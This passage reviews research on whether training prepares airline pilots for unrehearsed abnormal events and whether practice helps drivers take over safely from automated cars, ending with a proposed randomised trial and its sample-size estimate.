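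In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams presented pilots with some abnormal events that followed the predictable scripts airlines often use in training, and others that arose less predictably, as they might on a real flight. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, the researchers found that responses learned in airline training may not carry over well to real flights. They recommended switching off the automation in some training so that pilots learn to recognise an abnormal situation without automated alerts.

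This fits the later stall experiment by Landman and colleagues, in which pilots who had practised a recovery only minutes earlier performed it worse when the stall surprised them. More repetitions of the same drill would probably not have helped those pilots much, because they already performed it better when they expected the stall. Many instructors had similarly told the working group that the hand-flown exercises in recurrent checks are so familiar and repetitive that they may not reveal a pilot's underlying skill.

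Practice seems to work better when it is varied and unpredictable. In a simulator trial, pilots who trained this way coped better with an unexpected situation than pilots who trained with predictable scenarios. The two groups did not differ significantly in the control tests, so the advantage probably came from recognising and adapting to a new situation rather than from better flying in general. Concepts may also transfer better than procedures. Dattel and co-workers found in 2009 that private pilots handled atypical landings better after reviewing the ideas behind landings and traffic patterns than after reviewing the procedures.

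The FAA's 2022 guidance reflects this evidence by recommending unexpected scenarios as well as familiar ones. One example it suggests is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control. That exercise is much more like the approach on which Asiana 214 crashed than the usual drill, an instrument approach with one engine out. But it will become familiar too once every crew expects it, so instructors would have to keep changing the scenarios.

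Practice can therefore transfer to events pilots have not rehearsed, provided the training makes them work out what is happening. It is much less clear how long the benefit lasts. An airline could study this by randomly varying the interval between such sessions and testing its pilots with a new failure each time.

### Takeover practice for drivers

Drivers have received much less training than pilots, and researchers have mostly tested whether training speeds up drivers' responses. *Highly automated driving* (2025), by Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, reports that a 2018 meta-analysis by Gold and co-workers found better takeover performance among drivers with prior takeover training. It also describes an experiment in which Sahaï and co-workers compared written material, a tutorial and practice at the wheel. Drivers who had practised took over faster, but they did not look around in ways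 that would help them take over well.

Sahaï and co-workers concluded that training mainly speeds up the last physical steps of a takeover. If so, trained drivers would grab the wheel sooner but be no more aware of a lorry alongside. The experiment did not measure takeover quality, so it cannot show whether the trained drivers were safer.

Schnebelen and colleagues tested whether 113 drivers could take over from an automated car and change lanes around an obstacle while faster vehicles approached. In a short training drive, each driver had switched the automation on and off twice in easy conditions. During the test, they were reading a text on a side screen when the car signalled them to take over within eight seconds. The best statistical model was about 71 percent accurate at predicting whether a driver would avoid a collision. Spatial working memory, hand-eye coordination and annual mileage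 were the most useful predictors.

The link with mileage suggests that ordinary driving may help maintain standby capacity. If so, drivers could lose some of that capacity if automation took over most of those miles. But people who drive a lot may differ from others in other ways, and the experiment did not test whether driving more improves takeovers.

Drivers seem to benefit quickly from practice. They are about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, but that comparison covers only one or two sessions. L3Pilot's simulator drivers completed six sessions, which kept them in regular practice. *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance* (Muslim, Itoh and colleagues, 2021) hints at the effect of longer gaps. Half of its 40 simulator drivers had used automated driving within the previous three months, and the other half were new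 to it. Each drove with four versions of a system for slow motorway traffic, and prior practice had a significant effect on reaction time.

The size of the benefit is unclear. Subgroup averages ranged from 4.66 seconds for older women with prior practice to 10.83 seconds for young men without it. But these two groups also differed in age and sex, had only five people each, and their averages came from different versions of the system. Follow-up comparisons did not show a clear difference between practised and unpractised drivers overall. Drivers were not randomly assigned to practice, so those who had tried automation earlier may simply have been more interested in it. None of the situations was urgent, and with some versions the driver could respond by pressing a button to approve or cancel a lane change.

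Four drivers on the Gothenburg test track released the buttons too early, which suggests that the benefit of practicing the right button presses may fade in less than an hour. In the obstacle experiments there, learning about the system's limits did not reliably protect drivers either.

Ordinary drivers have no equivalent of the pilot's 90-day rule or annual check. A driver could learn to use conditional automation from a salesperson or a manual, go a year without an urgent takeover request, and then get one at 130 km/h. Scheduled handovers at motorway exits would provide some practice with the controls. No one has tested whether a year of such handovers helps a driver deal with a blocked lane, or whether a short simulator session every few months would help more.

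A trial could answer this by randomly assigning new owners to no practice, routine handovers or varied surprise scenarios, then testing each group with an unrehearsed hazard after one, six and twelve months. It would have to be larger than most experiments so far. If practice halved the share of drivers who fail from 20 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That number would triple if they tested different people at each interval to keep the first test from serving as practice for the next.
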